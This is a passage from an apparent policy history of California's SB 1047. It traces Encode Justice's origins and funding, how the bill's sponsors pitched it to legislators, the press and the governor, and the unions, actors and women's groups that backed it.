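Accounts of the founding differ slightly. According to Mic's *These young activists are battling all-knowing tech* (2021), Revanur launched Encode Justice that summer to fight the measure, and she and 15 other teenagers wrote op-eds, ran phone banks and held events. Politico's *Meet the Greta Thunberg of AI* (2023) reported that she volunteered in the campaign and that the group emerged from it. Both can be true. Revanur told the Bulletin that Encode Justice began only as a campaign about one ballot measure and became a permanent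 organization after the vote.

A more recent biography, Encode's *Sneha Revanur*, leaves out Proposition 25 and says Revanur founded the group when she realized that advocacy would be crucial "as AI got more important". That fits Encode's current work, but the members Mic interviewed in 2021 talked about discrimination and surveillance.

Voters rejected Proposition 25 by about 13 percentage points. A few dozen teenagers probably had little effect on a margin that large. The bail industry and some civil rights advocates also campaigned for a "no" vote. Human Rights Watch (2020), in *Californians Should Reject Proposition 25*, objected to racially biased risk tools and to giving judges nearly unlimited discretion to jail people. The result also preserved the cash bail system, which Revanur considered unjust.

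### Surveillance and the White House

Encode Justice next campaigned for a federal ban on government use of facial recognition. One of its officers, Damilola Awofisayo, had missed the first week of a summer program after facial recognition software matched her name to someone else's picture. By the end of 2021, the group had 250 members in 25 countries, according to Mic.

Encode Justice's members did not think removing bias would make the technology acceptable. Alexandra Raphling, who edited the group's blog, argued that a perfectly neutral system would still violate civil liberties by letting the government watch everyone. Revanur said such algorithms were dangerous whether or not they were accurate. So before the group took up the risks of very capable models, it was already worried about AI that worked well.

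In 2022, the group lobbied the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy over its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles. Alondra Nelson, who led that project, told The Washington Post that Encode Justice had brought policy issues "to life", for example by describing students' anxiety about facial recognition cameras in school hallways (*The young activists shaking up the kids' online safety debate*, 2023). Revanur welcomed the blueprint but told the Bulletin that the country still needed enforceable rules.

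### How the agenda widened

The change came in 2023, and Politico traced it to a February *New York Times* article about a conversation with a manipulative AI chatbot. Revanur became increasingly preoccupied with generative AI. By the end of the summer, Encode Justice and other youth organizations had sent Congress and the White House a letter asking for more young people on AI advisory boards. Revanur said her group had been "somewhat skeptical" about the risks of generative AI and was "pivoting" with the letter.

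In October 2023, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute wrote a letter to congressional leaders, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, which listed algorithmic bias, disinformation and job losses alongside chemical weapons and the loss of human control over AI. The two groups told Congress to reject "the false choice" between current harms and future catastrophes.

The letter argued for treating them together because the same regulator could look for both. It proposed federal licenses for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses of more specialized ones. Independent evaluators would check for discrimination and manipulation as well as for help with weapons of mass destruction. A company could not release an advanced system until it had shown that the system was fair and safe and that its benefits outweighed its risks.

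SB 1047 was milder. It did not require licenses, and it left out discrimination. The letter's two main examples were GPT-4, which users had tricked into giving bomb-making instructions, and a drug-discovery program that could design chemical weapons. The bill's computing threshold would have excluded even these systems. Encode Justice accepted a bill that dealt with only one part of its agenda when it sponsored SB 1047.

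That compromise was easier to accept because the Legislature had other bills on the issues it left out. Senator Scott Wiener told Goldman that bills on algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes were also advancing, and that "you can't do everything in one bill". Sunny Gandhi, Encode Justice's vice president of political affairs, told her that the group tried to focus on "super-reasonable issues" and had not expected such a large counter-offensive.

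### The AI 2030 platform

In May 2024, while SB 1047 was still in the Senate, Encode Justice set out its whole agenda in *AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024). It made 22 recommendations for governments and companies to carry out by 2030. All five authors were 22 or younger.

The recommendations covered catastrophic risk as well as Encode Justice's older concerns. Thirteen came under trust and basic rights, including labels on AI-generated content, limits on deepfakes, independent audits of systems that affect people's rights, and a way for people to seek redress when those systems harm them. Three dealt with jobs and inequality, and two with autonomous weapons. The last four called for international cooperation, partly to prevent biological attacks and sabotage of critical infrastructure.

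One of those last four resembled SB 1047. Under it, national governments would track the training of foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes), require evaluations of the most advanced ones, and hold negligent developers liable. The platform also warned that AI would concentrate market power, which was the main concern of Economic Security California Action.

The authors argued on moral grounds for keeping everything on one agenda, because their generation already lived with bias and disinformation and would also have to live with whatever more powerful systems did later. Revanur had made a similar argument about Proposition 25, which would have shaped the justice system that young people inherited. In 2023 she told TIME that lawmakers had taken decades to seriously consider regulating social media, even after its effects on young people were well documented, and called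 this a warning about AI.

The argument from inheritance supports giving young people a say, but it doesn't settle what lawmakers should do first. A legislature has limited time, and the staff and volunteers who campaigned for SB 1047 could have worked on a discrimination bill instead. The social media comparison is also stronger for harms that build up gradually than for a catastrophe nobody has seen. Supporters of SB 1047 could reply that waiting for evidence is especially dangerous when the first clear evidence might be the disaster itself.

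AI 2030 appeared three months after Wiener introduced SB 1047 with Encode Justice as a sponsor, so it cannot explain why the group joined, and the 2023 statements are better evidence.

### Did safety funding change the agenda?

Critics of SB 1047 suspected that money from the AI safety community was behind the support for it. In Encode Justice's case, the known dates are mostly evidence against this.

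| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2023, by summer | Revanur says the group is "pivoting"; its main funder is the Omidyar Network |
| October 2023 | Joint letter with the Future of Life Institute |
| February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 and names Encode Justice as a sponsor |
| May 2024 | Encode Justice publishes AI 2030 |
| Second half of 2024 | The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends $50,000 for the group |
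| February 2025 | The Future of Life Institute publishes a $250,000 grant |
| 2025 | The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends $516,000 |

The Omidyar Network belongs to eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The Washington Post described it as a major funder of critics of large technology companies. So in 2023, Encode Justice depended mainly on a funder whose interests were closer to Economic Security California Action's than to the Center for AI Safety's.

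The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) directs money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, much of it to AI safety groups. Its list of grants for the second half of 2023 includes $420,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund but none for Encode Justice. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) recommended $50,000 for Encode Justice and about $1.6 million for the Action Fund.

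Of the three panels of advisers in that round, only the "Freedom" panel recommended money for Encode Justice, while the main and "Fairness" panels recommended none. The rest of the $50,000 came from a calculation that averaged the preferences of all the advisers. If Tallinn's advisers had regarded the group as an important vehicle for AI safety in 2024, they would probably have recommended more.

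The larger sums came after Newsom's veto. The Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) lists $250,000 for general support, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $516,000 for the same purpose. With the 2024 grant, the total is $816,000, a lot for a group that teenagers started as a volunteer campaign.

These records do not rule out that money influenced Encode Justice. Groups can change direction in the hope of future grants, and Encode Justice was already working with the Future of Life Institute in October 2023. Grant lists also leave out private gifts. Encode's *Donate* page now names both safety funders, along with others such as the Heising-Simons Foundation and the Archewell Foundation, but gives no dates or amounts. Encode says there that it refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies, though it has accepted donations from those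 companies' ordinary employees.

Publicity may have been a stronger incentive than grants. Revanur told the Bulletin that Encode Justice would not have received so much attention without the "explosion of interest" in AI during 2023, and that it had entered the field at exactly the right moment. A group that still talked only about bail software and school cameras would have attracted fewer reporters that year. But that interest also gave its members new reasons to worry, so it doesn't show whether they were motivated by conviction or ambition.

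The likeliest explanation is that the group's concerns widened first and safety funders helped it grow afterwards. Revanur announced the change when a funder outside the AI safety community was providing most of the group's funding, and its earlier suspicion of technology companies extended easily to the makers of large models. In her 2024 TIME article *We Must Put an End to AI's Culture of Secrecy*, she accused AI companies of breaking public promises to the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute about their latest models. SB 1047 addressed that complaint through published safety protocols and protection for whistleblowers.

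### What the group brought to the campaign

Encode Justice could provide young Californians to speak for themselves, as Revanur did at the Assembly hearing in June 2024. It also had experience persuading California voters. Its members had run phone banks in 2020, when most of them came from Revanur's school or others nearby.

By May 2024, Encode Justice claimed 1,000 members under 25, whom it had recruited in about 30 countries. Only those in California could call a state legislator as a constituent, so the total is a poor guide to how many people the group could mobilize for SB 1047.

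Encode Justice's work on bail and surveillance made it harder to accuse the coalition of ignoring the harms AI was already causing. The Action Fund had no comparable record. Still, a civil rights group that wanted protection from biased software could reasonably work on another bill instead.

The press already knew Revanur well. TIME had put her on its 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI, and others had repeated Politico's comparison of her to the climate activist Greta Thunberg. KQED's *Meet the 19-Year-Old From Silicon Valley Leading the Youth-Led Charge on AI* (2024) introduced her to California's public radio listeners while the Legislature was considering the bill. AI 2030 also brought coverage in the Washington Post, CNN and Fortune.

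The platform also showed that the group could reach many people outside AI safety. Its signers included Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland; Maya Wiley, who led a large coalition of American civil rights groups; the economist Daron Acemoglu; and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Researchers known for warning about catastrophe, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, also signed. In the South China Morning Post article *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030* (2024), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, said the platform's combination of "inclusivity and safety" had attracted her.

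The AI 2030 platform gave the SB 1047 coalition a list of prominent people who had agreed that AI needed regulation and who already knew one of the bill's sponsors. Some of the bill's later support came from actors, whom Encode Justice was well placed to approach. Signing AI 2030 did not commit anyone to SB 1047, though, and a signer may have cared about only one of the platform's five themes.

### Standing with lawmakers

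Anita Chabria's September 2025 *Los Angeles Times* column, *Tech bros hate this college student*, described how the group's reputation had changed in Sacramento. Lea-Ann Tratten, the lobbyist who worked on SB 1047, told her that lawmakers had at first treated Revanur and her colleagues with a "who are you, you're nothing" attitude. By 2025, Tratten said, they had "an equal seat at the table" with the technology companies. Chabria wrote that detractors called the group's members "backpack kids".

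If Encode had hired Tratten, as the column says, she was praising a client and, indirectly, her own work. She also spoke a year after the SB 1047 campaign, as legislators prepared to vote on SB 53, so her assessment may describe the group's position in 2025 better than its position in 2024.

There is independent evidence that officials took young activists seriously, though most of it comes from Washington. Vice President Kamala Harris invited Revanur to a meeting on AI in July 2023. Revanur also belonged to Design It For Us, a youth coalition that lobbied for a federal bill, the Kids Online Safety Act. The bill's lead sponsor, Senator Richard Blumenthal, told the Washington Post that youth activists had "significantly changed my perspective". A Democratic aide said they had helped persuade senators to drop a requirement that teenagers get parental consent to use online platforms.

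The clearest sign of respect in Sacramento in 2024 was that Wiener chose Revanur as a witness in June. He was already on her side, so his choice is weak evidence of how undecided legislators saw her. Technology companies could offer those legislators campaign contributions and jobs in their districts, and Encode Justice could offer neither.

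## How the sponsors presented the bill to different audiences

For its hearing on 2 April 2024, the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted letters from all three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety wrote about experts' warnings, Encode Justice described the bill's safeguards, and Economic Security California Action wrote about the three companies that dominated cloud computing. The committee's staff chose the passages, so the full letters may have overlapped more than the quoted passages do.

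The Center's letter began with what AI could do for health care and scientific research, then quoted the Center's 2023 statement on extinction. It also cited a recent warning from Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, that unchecked AI could lead to a financial meltdown, and a recent call by scientists from the United States and China for "red lines" around some kinds of AI development. The best evidence came from the testing nonprofit METR, which had written that it was "no longer obvious" that systems more capable than GPT-4 and Claude would be unable to copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm. That was a good reason to test the next generation of models, as the bill required. Gensler's warning was less relevant because a financial crisis was not among the harms the bill named.

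Committee staff had to work out what the bill would require and of whom, and Encode Justice addressed those questions in the style of a technical policy group. It listed four safeguards: testing models before release, protecting them from hackers, restricting any dangerous abilities, and monitoring them after release, with a shutdown if necessary. It pointed out that no publicly known model was large enough to fall under the bill, and that the bill would not burden smaller startups or the businesses and universities that used AI tools. The passage did not mention young people or algorithmic bias, the subjects the group was known for.

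### The April hearing

Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice and Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund testified at the hearing, while Teri Olle only registered Economic Security California Action's support. Revanur made a different case from the one in her group's letter. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), she told the senators that social media had left her peers addicted to screens and "nudged to suicide". She then described two new OpenAI products, one for generating realistic video and one for imitating voices, and said a handful of companies were reshaping her generation's future without its consent. She asked for safety standards, and for CalCompute so that young innovators could compete.

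Her examples were only loosely related to what SB 1047 covered. The bill would have done nothing about addictive apps, and a fake video or cloned voice would not normally have counted as a critical harm. The examples were better evidence of how technology companies behave and how late legislators tend to react. A senator who had never thought about AI and biological weapons could follow that argument, but might have left thinking the bill dealt with deepfakes.

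Calvin kept to the Action Fund's subject, AI safety. He said that four years earlier OpenAI's models had struggled to count to ten, and that they could now write software and steer robots. He cited the Biden administration's concern that the next generation might help people carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons, and named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as supporters of the bill. The chair told him to wrap up.

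The sponsors talked about catastrophes such as attacks on the power grid, which were easier for legislators to picture and closer to the text of the bill. Calvin did not repeat the sentence about extinction from the Center's letter. The word "extinction" is also missing from the sponsors' June testimony, Encode Justice's August op-ed and the sponsors' joint statement after the veto.

Two senators responded to Revanur's testimony. María Elena Durazo said she was impressed by Revanur's remarks on equity, but added that millions of Californians still had no internet connection and asked Senator Scott Wiener to be more deliberate about including them. Wiener replied by citing CalCompute, the pricing rule and another legislator's bill on algorithmic discrimination. Roger Niello, a Republican, doubted that one state could prevent harm from AI developed elsewhere. But he recalled Revanur's remark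 that all eyes were on California, and said he would not vote no because the state had a chance to guide other governments. Neither comment proves that Revanur changed a vote, but no senator referred to Calvin's testimony.

### The Assembly hearing in June

By the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 18 June, industry had organized against the bill, and Wiener changed his pitch. In April he had named responsible development as the bill's first goal and competition as its second. In June he put competition and innovation first, according to the transcript published by CalMatters. He reminded the committee that he represented San Francisco, the center of the AI industry, and said that the bill was not about regulating startups.

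Revanur spoke first for the sponsors, and most of her testimony could have come from Economic Security California Action. She said that public trust in the largest AI companies was crumbling because they were racing to release powerful models while the public bore the risks. She argued that nobody could rely on an industry to regulate itself when safety cut into its profits, and that a public computing cluster would "democratize" innovation. She also said that big technology companies were spreading fear about a bill that resembled promises they had already made. She mentioned the future her generation would inherit but did not name any kind of disaster the bill was meant to prevent.

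That group's witness, Ari Kagan, sounded more like the Action Fund. He introduced himself as the founder of a startup that used AI to help nonprofits build donation software. He described "an extremely narrow category of risks", such as an attack that wiped out California's electric grid or another global pandemic, and did not mention monopolies or CalCompute. He said existing models did not pose these risks, but the next generation might. He accused opponents of wanting to wait for "an AI Chernobyl or Three Mile Island" before acting.

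The Action Fund knew the most about these dangers but had its partners speak. A warning about a pandemic may have been more persuasive from Kagan, who had built an AI product, because opponents could not easily dismiss him as afraid of technology. He could also respond as a fellow entrepreneur to the opponents' witness, who came from a small San Diego company that used AI to forecast the weather for farmers and conservation groups. The witness feared that liability for the developers of large models would hurt the small companies that built on them, but admitted that the bill would not cover the company's own model. Neither Kagan nor the witness ran a company that would have had to comply, so neither could say from experience what compliance would cost.

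Revanur and Kagan both argued for turning voluntary commitments into law, but for different reasons. Revanur expected companies to put profit ahead of safety. Kagan said that relying on promises would put responsible companies at a disadvantage to rivals that skipped safety tests, and that a law would "level the playing field". Legislators could therefore find an acceptable reason for the bill whether they disliked large technology companies or admired them.

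Wiener directed his case at the second kind of legislator. He described the bill or his approach as "light touch" at least six times during the hearing. He said he had refused requests for licenses, strict liability and lawsuits by private citizens. He was asking companies only for safety tests that they said they were already doing or planned to do. Chris Painter of METR, which took no position on the bill, gave him some support on cost. Painter estimated that testing the models then available took a matter of weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and several million. This matched Calvin's estimate of testing costs as a share of training costs.

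Joe Patterson, the committee's vice chair, told Wiener that nobody else had described the bill to him as "light touch". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the chair, defended the bill and called CalCompute perhaps one of its most amazing features, but she preferred the word "reasonable".

Patterson also found a weakness in Wiener's argument about liability. Wiener had said the bill created much narrower liability than ordinary injury law, under which anyone harmed by a model could already try to sue its developer. Patterson asked whether the bill would stop those lawsuits, and Wiener said it would not. So the bill could only add to a company's legal exposure, even if it added little. Wiener also told the committee that the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophe. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, on the campaign website, correctly listed imminent threats to public safety as another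 ground for suing.

### The press and the public

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice drew on every sponsor's themes in an August op-ed for CalMatters, *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point*. He began with AI systems that could create biological weapons or crash critical infrastructure, and said these were not science fiction. He then accused Google and Meta of lobbying against safety requirements after making grand promises about safety. He wrote that the bill applied only to companies spending "hundreds of millions" on the most advanced models, although the threshold was $100 million. The Santa Monica Daily Press, a local newspaper, reprinted the op-ed as *California must not fall for tech industry's false choices on AI safety*.

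Gandhi also attacked the "effective accelerationists", a Silicon Valley movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible, as zealots. He presented himself as a digital native optimistic about technology, and complained that people mistook young activists for Luddites. This was a useful defense for a youth group that had long opposed surveillance software. He ended by warning that AI would disproportionately harm vulnerable groups and young people. That is easier to show for biased software than for a pandemic or a blackout, which could harm almost anyone.

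Olle was harsher about the industry. When the Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, she said in Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024) that Big Tech had put profits ahead of the public interest for decades. She urged Newsom to sign the bill so that a few chief executives and investors could not decide what was safe for millions of people. She also called CalCompute a public option for AI development and promised that the safety rules would not hamper progress.

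In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, another press release from that day, Wiener called SB 1047 "a light touch, commonsense measure", while Olle said it was time to "hold Big Tech accountable". Calvin was friendlier, crediting the bill to months of constructive work with industry, academics and open-source developers. The release also quoted Hinton, who wanted legislation "with real teeth".

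The campaign website's main explanation of the bill was for readers who worried about the effect on innovation, and it did not attack Big Tech. The campaign assured these readers that most startups would have few or no new duties and that developers could still release models openly after testing them. But the campaign had mixed provisions from different versions of the bill. In the summary at the top, a covered model had to exceed both the computing threshold and the $100 million floor. An answer further down also included "other models with similar capabilities", a test from the spring version, though these too had to cost more than $100 million. A company that spent more than $100 million on a model but stayed below the computing threshold would have found two different answers about whether the bill applied.

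In September the campaign focused on Governor Newsom and asked the public to contact him. *How to help pass crucial AI safety legislation with ten minutes of effort* advised supporters to write a short, simple letter about why the risks were serious and how the bill would keep people safe. It said that complex, philosophical or highly technical points were "not necessary or useful", and that letters from Californians, parents and people who did not usually follow technology would be especially helpful. The guide gave a Center for AI Safety email address for anyone who wanted to host a letter-writing event, so the sponsor with the most technical expertise was helping to run a campaign that discouraged highly technical arguments.

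*Join the SB 1047 coalition* included the campaign's scripts for calls and online messages. In them, the campaign argued that the public could not trust the technology industry to regulate itself and that governments already regulated other industries where safety was at risk. It also flattered Newsom by recalling his leadership on climate change and marriage equality. The scripts did not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks. The argument was close to Olle's case against the industry, without her anger, and callers needed to know very little about AI to make it.

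The guide also suggested that supporters draft personalized letters for friends and relatives, then send each person the finished letter. The governor's office would have received letters from people outside the AI safety community, some of whom had only agreed to sign what a friend had written. A large number of these letters would show how well the campaign could organize, but would be weaker evidence that each signer cared about the issue.

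### After the veto

The three sponsors and Wiener published their reactions together in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), and each sponsor returned to its own theme. Calvin warned that catastrophic threats might develop quickly and called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety. Olle blamed the influence of a wealthy industry that wanted to protect its profits. Gandhi said that young people should not inherit a world harmed by careless AI development, though he also mentioned power failures and biological weapons.

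Wiener's language changed the most. A month after calling the bill a light touch, he called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in "oversight of massive corporations". He no longer needed to reassure undecided legislators or the governor, and could speak to the bill's supporters.

Nobody mentioned CalCompute in the joint statement, but Economic Security California Action put it in the subheading of a separate release that day. Natalie Foster, president of the group's parent organization, later wrote in CalMatters (2025) that most coverage had centered on safety and that CalCompute had been "hidden in the bill". The sponsors were partly responsible for this. Revanur promoted CalCompute at both hearings, but Kagan, who represented the group that cared most about it, used his two minutes to discuss catastrophic risk.

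### "Light touch" and "hold Big Tech accountable"

The table shows what the main speakers told each audience.

| Speaker | Audience | Stated problem | Stated remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, April letter | Senate Judiciary Committee | Expert warnings about extinction and dangerous new capabilities | Precautions by developers of powerful models |
| Encode Justice, April letter | Senate Judiciary Committee | Security risks from models that did not yet exist | Testing, cybersecurity, limits on dangerous uses and monitoring |
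| Calvin, 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons | Basic safeguards for the largest systems |
| Revanur, 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | Social media's harm to young people, and a few companies shaping their future | Safety standards and CalCompute |
| Revanur, 18 June | Assembly privacy committee | Companies racing ahead at the public's expense | Legal duties and a public computing cluster |
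| Kagan, 18 June | Assembly privacy committee | Attacks on the grid, and pandemics | The same safety rules for every leading company |
| Wiener, 18 June | Assembly privacy committee | Extreme risks, and promises that future executives might break | "Light touch" safety tests |
| Gandhi, August | Newspaper readers | Biological weapons, infrastructure failures and Big Tech lobbying | Safety rules for the most expensive models |
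| Olle, 28 August | Press and governor | Big Tech's power and pursuit of profit | Safety rules and CalCompute |
| Campaign scripts, September | Governor, through callers and letter writers | An industry that cannot regulate itself | Required safety tests |

Most of these messages were compatible, because a law can require little of companies and still hold them accountable for doing it. SB 1047 would have left developers to test their own models, which supports Wiener's description, and allowed the Attorney General to sue those that failed to take proper care, which supports Olle's. The sponsors could also agree that the duties were modest for honest companies and that only the largest companies would have them. The phrase "common sense" suited either argument, and Wiener, Calvin, Revanur, Gandhi and Olle all used it to describe the bill or its safeguards.

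The messages conflicted on how much power the bill would take from companies. Olle said that it would let the public decide how AI benefited society, and that chief executives would no longer decide what was safe. To reassure developers, supporters wrote on the campaign website that developers would assess their own models and would not have to wait for anyone's permission. The website's description was closer to the bill's text, under which a company would still have made the first decision about whether its model was safe to release, though the state could have challenged that decision in court. CalCompute might have given the public more influence over what people built with AI, but by late August the bill required only a plan for it.

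A smaller tension concerned how companies were behaving. Wiener defended the bill as a set of precautions that leading developers already took or had promised to take, while Revanur said they were racing ahead without regard for the risks. Both could be partly right, because companies can test their models and still release them too quickly. But a legislator who believed Wiener about the companies' good conduct would see a new law as less urgent. Wiener responded that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or how much pressure they would face to make money.

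At the two hearings, no legislator complained that the sponsors contradicted each other. Patterson doubted Wiener's description of the bill as "light touch" because it differed from what other people had told him. Olle's attacks on Big Tech may have made the two accounts harder to reconcile, since companies that already feared the bill could read in Wiener's own press release that one of its sponsors wanted to curb their "unchecked power".

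## Unions, actors and women's groups: who joined beyond the AI safety community

When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, a few of its backers already came from outside the AI safety community. Besides the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and two startup founders, his office quoted Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological programs. Weber wanted developers to protect powerful models from theft by foreign adversaries. Both men had worked in national security, which deals with the kinds of disasters the bill covered.

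Wiener's office quoted no unions, performers or women's groups. Most of them joined seven months later, when the bill awaited only the governor's decision.

### The committee lists

Committee staff in California list the organizations that register a position on a bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed 38 supporters besides the three sponsors for its April hearing, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 36 in June. The table groups them by their usual work, though a few could fit in several rows.

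| Type of supporter | April | June |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety and technology nonprofits, including student groups | 15 | 12 |
| Companies and investors, mostly small technology firms | 21 | 20 |
| Unions | 1 | 1 |
| Progressive and community groups | 1 | 2 |
| Universities | 0 | 1 |

The one union listed as a supporter in April was a district council of the Iron Workers, and the one progressive group was Indivisible CA StateStrong, a network of local activists. The Senate committee's staff nonetheless wrote that the bill had the support of "a host of tech companies and labor organizations". In July, Garry Tan of Y Combinator mocked the bill's supporters as effective altruists, with some basis in the official lists of supporters.

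The Iron Workers, the Future of Life Institute, the Foresight Institute, ForHumanity and the AI startup Imbue were listed as supporters in April but not in June. At least three of the five probably still supported the bill. The Future of Life Institute spoke for it at the June hearing, and the sponsors still counted the Iron Workers and Imbue as supporters in September. The June list added SEIU California, the Latino Community Foundation and Chapman University.

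The number of names is a poor measure of effort. Assembly committee staff quoted a single letter from "a coalition of labs, startups, and other entities", so some supporters had only signed a joint letter. The California Chamber of Commerce also wrote on behalf of a coalition.

The opponents' list grew much faster, from nine organizations in April to 21 in June, counting the two that wanted amendments. Some of the new opponents had no obvious connection to AI, such as the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, a trade group for companies that supply traffic barriers. In the spring, the Chamber's side did more than the sponsors to recruit groups from outside its own field.

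By the end of September, support for the bill had spread beyond the AI safety community. In their joint statement after the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action named five labor organizations, the National Organization for Women, the Latino Community Foundation and Parents Together, a family advocacy group. They also counted more than 180 artists, 70 academic researchers and 120 employees of leading AI companies. They said over 4,000 people had called the governor's office that month and over 7,000 had signed a petition from Accountable Tech, which campaigns against large technology companies.

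The sponsors called this coalition bipartisan, though most of the political organizations they named were on the left. Elon Musk was the best-known supporter on the right, but he had worried about AI for years, so his support did little to show that the bill had attracted people who weren't already concerned.

### The unions

SEIU California, which represents health care, janitorial and public workers, was the first large union to join after the Iron Workers. Its lobbyist, Kimberly Rosenberger, spoke at the June hearing only after the last opponent had finished. According to the transcript published by CalMatters, she apologized for trying to be in two places at once and registered the union's support without giving reasons.

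SEIU supported SB 1047, and CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reported that it also backed the successor bill, SB 53. The union was valuable to the sponsors partly because of its standing in Sacramento, where it had long relationships with Democratic legislators that the Action Fund lacked.

SAG-AFTRA, the union of film, television and radio performers, backed SB 1047 in September in a letter to Governor Newsom. The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* made the letter public, along with two from women's groups. SAG-AFTRA wrote about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of biological weapons, then described its members' experience of deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses. It called the bill "a measured first step".

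SB 1047 would have done nothing about deepfakes or stolen likenesses, but the actors' union had little reason to rely on voluntary commitments from AI companies. Its members had to strike for 118 days in 2023, partly over studios' use of AI, to win a requirement that studios get a performer's informed consent before creating a digital replica.

SAG-AFTRA was tracking 18 other AI bills in 2024, mostly on replicas, deepfakes and copyright. SB 1047 was the first AI bill the union had backed outside its own industry, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*.

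On 17 September, Newsom signed two bills on digital replicas that the union had fought for. Its president, Fran Drescher, called it "a momentous day" for members (Fortune, 2024). A week later she signed another letter supporting SB 1047, which suggests that the union had not backed the safety bill only to gain leverage for its own bills.

An anonymous person in contact with the performers told The Verge that some felt Newsom had "played them" by signing the digital replica bills with great publicity so that people would overlook a veto of SB 1047.

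Other performers treated SB 1047 as part of a package. The voice actors' association NAVA (2024) posted a joint letter, dated 19 September, asking Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, which required developers to publish information about the data they used to train AI. Voice actors had an obvious interest in knowing whether companies had trained models on their recordings, but they had no more interest than anyone else in the risks SB 1047 addressed, such as those involving power grids and pathogens.

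### The women's groups

The National Organization for Women (NOW), which has about 500,000 members, and Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women, also wrote to Newsom in September. Neither usually worked on catastrophic risk.

NOW's president, Christian Nunes, cited experts' warnings about AI and wrote that the dangers would fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, including women. She told The Verge that NOW was worried about how unregulated AI affected women and had supported efforts to ban nonconsensual deepfakes. Nunes also saw SB 1047 as part of a larger effort to hold Big Tech accountable, which was Economic Security California Action's argument for the bill.

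Her claim about women is well founded for deepfake pornography, but SB 1047 didn't cover that. For the harms it did cover, such as a pandemic or a blackout, she needed evidence that women suffer more than men, which experts' warnings about AI don't provide.

Fund Her's letter was closer to the Action Fund's concerns. The group warned of a race to build "the first independent thinking AI", after which it would be too late to impose safeguards. This is a version of the fear of losing control over AI, which the sponsors had mostly avoided in public. Fund Her's founder, Valerie McGinty, told The Verge that social media had harmed children and that the damage had proved hard to reverse. NOW's letter and Sneha Revanur's April testimony included similar comparisons.

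Nunes also reminded Newsom that women had voted for him repeatedly, partly because of his support for reproductive rights, equal pay and paid family leave. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety appealed to Newsom's ambition, saying SB 1047 could be his "Pat Brown moment", a reference to the governor who signed a pioneering law on car exhaust in 1966.

Newsom had practically invited this kind of lobbying when he said in an interview that his decision on such bills could depend on how persuasive the last caller was (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI*, 2024).

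### The artists' letter

On 24 September, more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published an open letter to Newsom. The signers included Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal, Shonda Rhimes, Ava DuVernay and Mark Hamill. Drescher, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator Duncan Crabtree-Ireland and 12 members of the union's national board signed too.

The artists thanked Newsom for the replica bills and wrote that SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone". They argued that serious threats from AI were no longer science fiction, and cited a letter in which more than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies had warned about biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. The artists were thus making the AI safety community's own argument, and they did not ask Newsom to treat the bill as a protection for jobs.

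"We voted for you," the letter's signers told Newsom, adding that they wanted to keep believing he would stand up for more than "a few Silicon Valley giants". Several had helped him defeat a 2021 attempt to recall him from office, and J.J. Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. Technology investors had also supported Newsom, so the letter set some of his allies against others.

Individual performers gave a wider range of reasons. Sean Astin, an actor on the union's board, wrote his own detailed letter arguing that no other bill would regulate the largest language models and the computing clusters behind them. Another board member, Jason Winston George, compared Hinton to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and said he was not afraid of AI but wanted guardrails. The Daily Dot's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* described a video in which Mark Ruffalo listed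 terrorist attacks, stolen jobs and deepfakes, although the bill addressed only terrorist attacks.

Like the Action Fund, the comedian Adam Conover wanted Newsom to sign the bill, but he dismissed talk of a "robot uprising", one of the main fears behind it, as mostly marketing. He supported the bill because, he said, the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks.

### Which sponsor recruited whom

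Of the bill's sponsors, Encode Justice most likely recruited the actors. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, wrote that the group had recruited more than 100 SAG-AFTRA members, and Joseph Gordon-Levitt had already signed its AI 2030 platform in May. An anonymous source told The Verge that one of the signers had written the artists' letter. Both accounts could be true, since Encode Justice could have collected signatures for a letter that an actor wrote.

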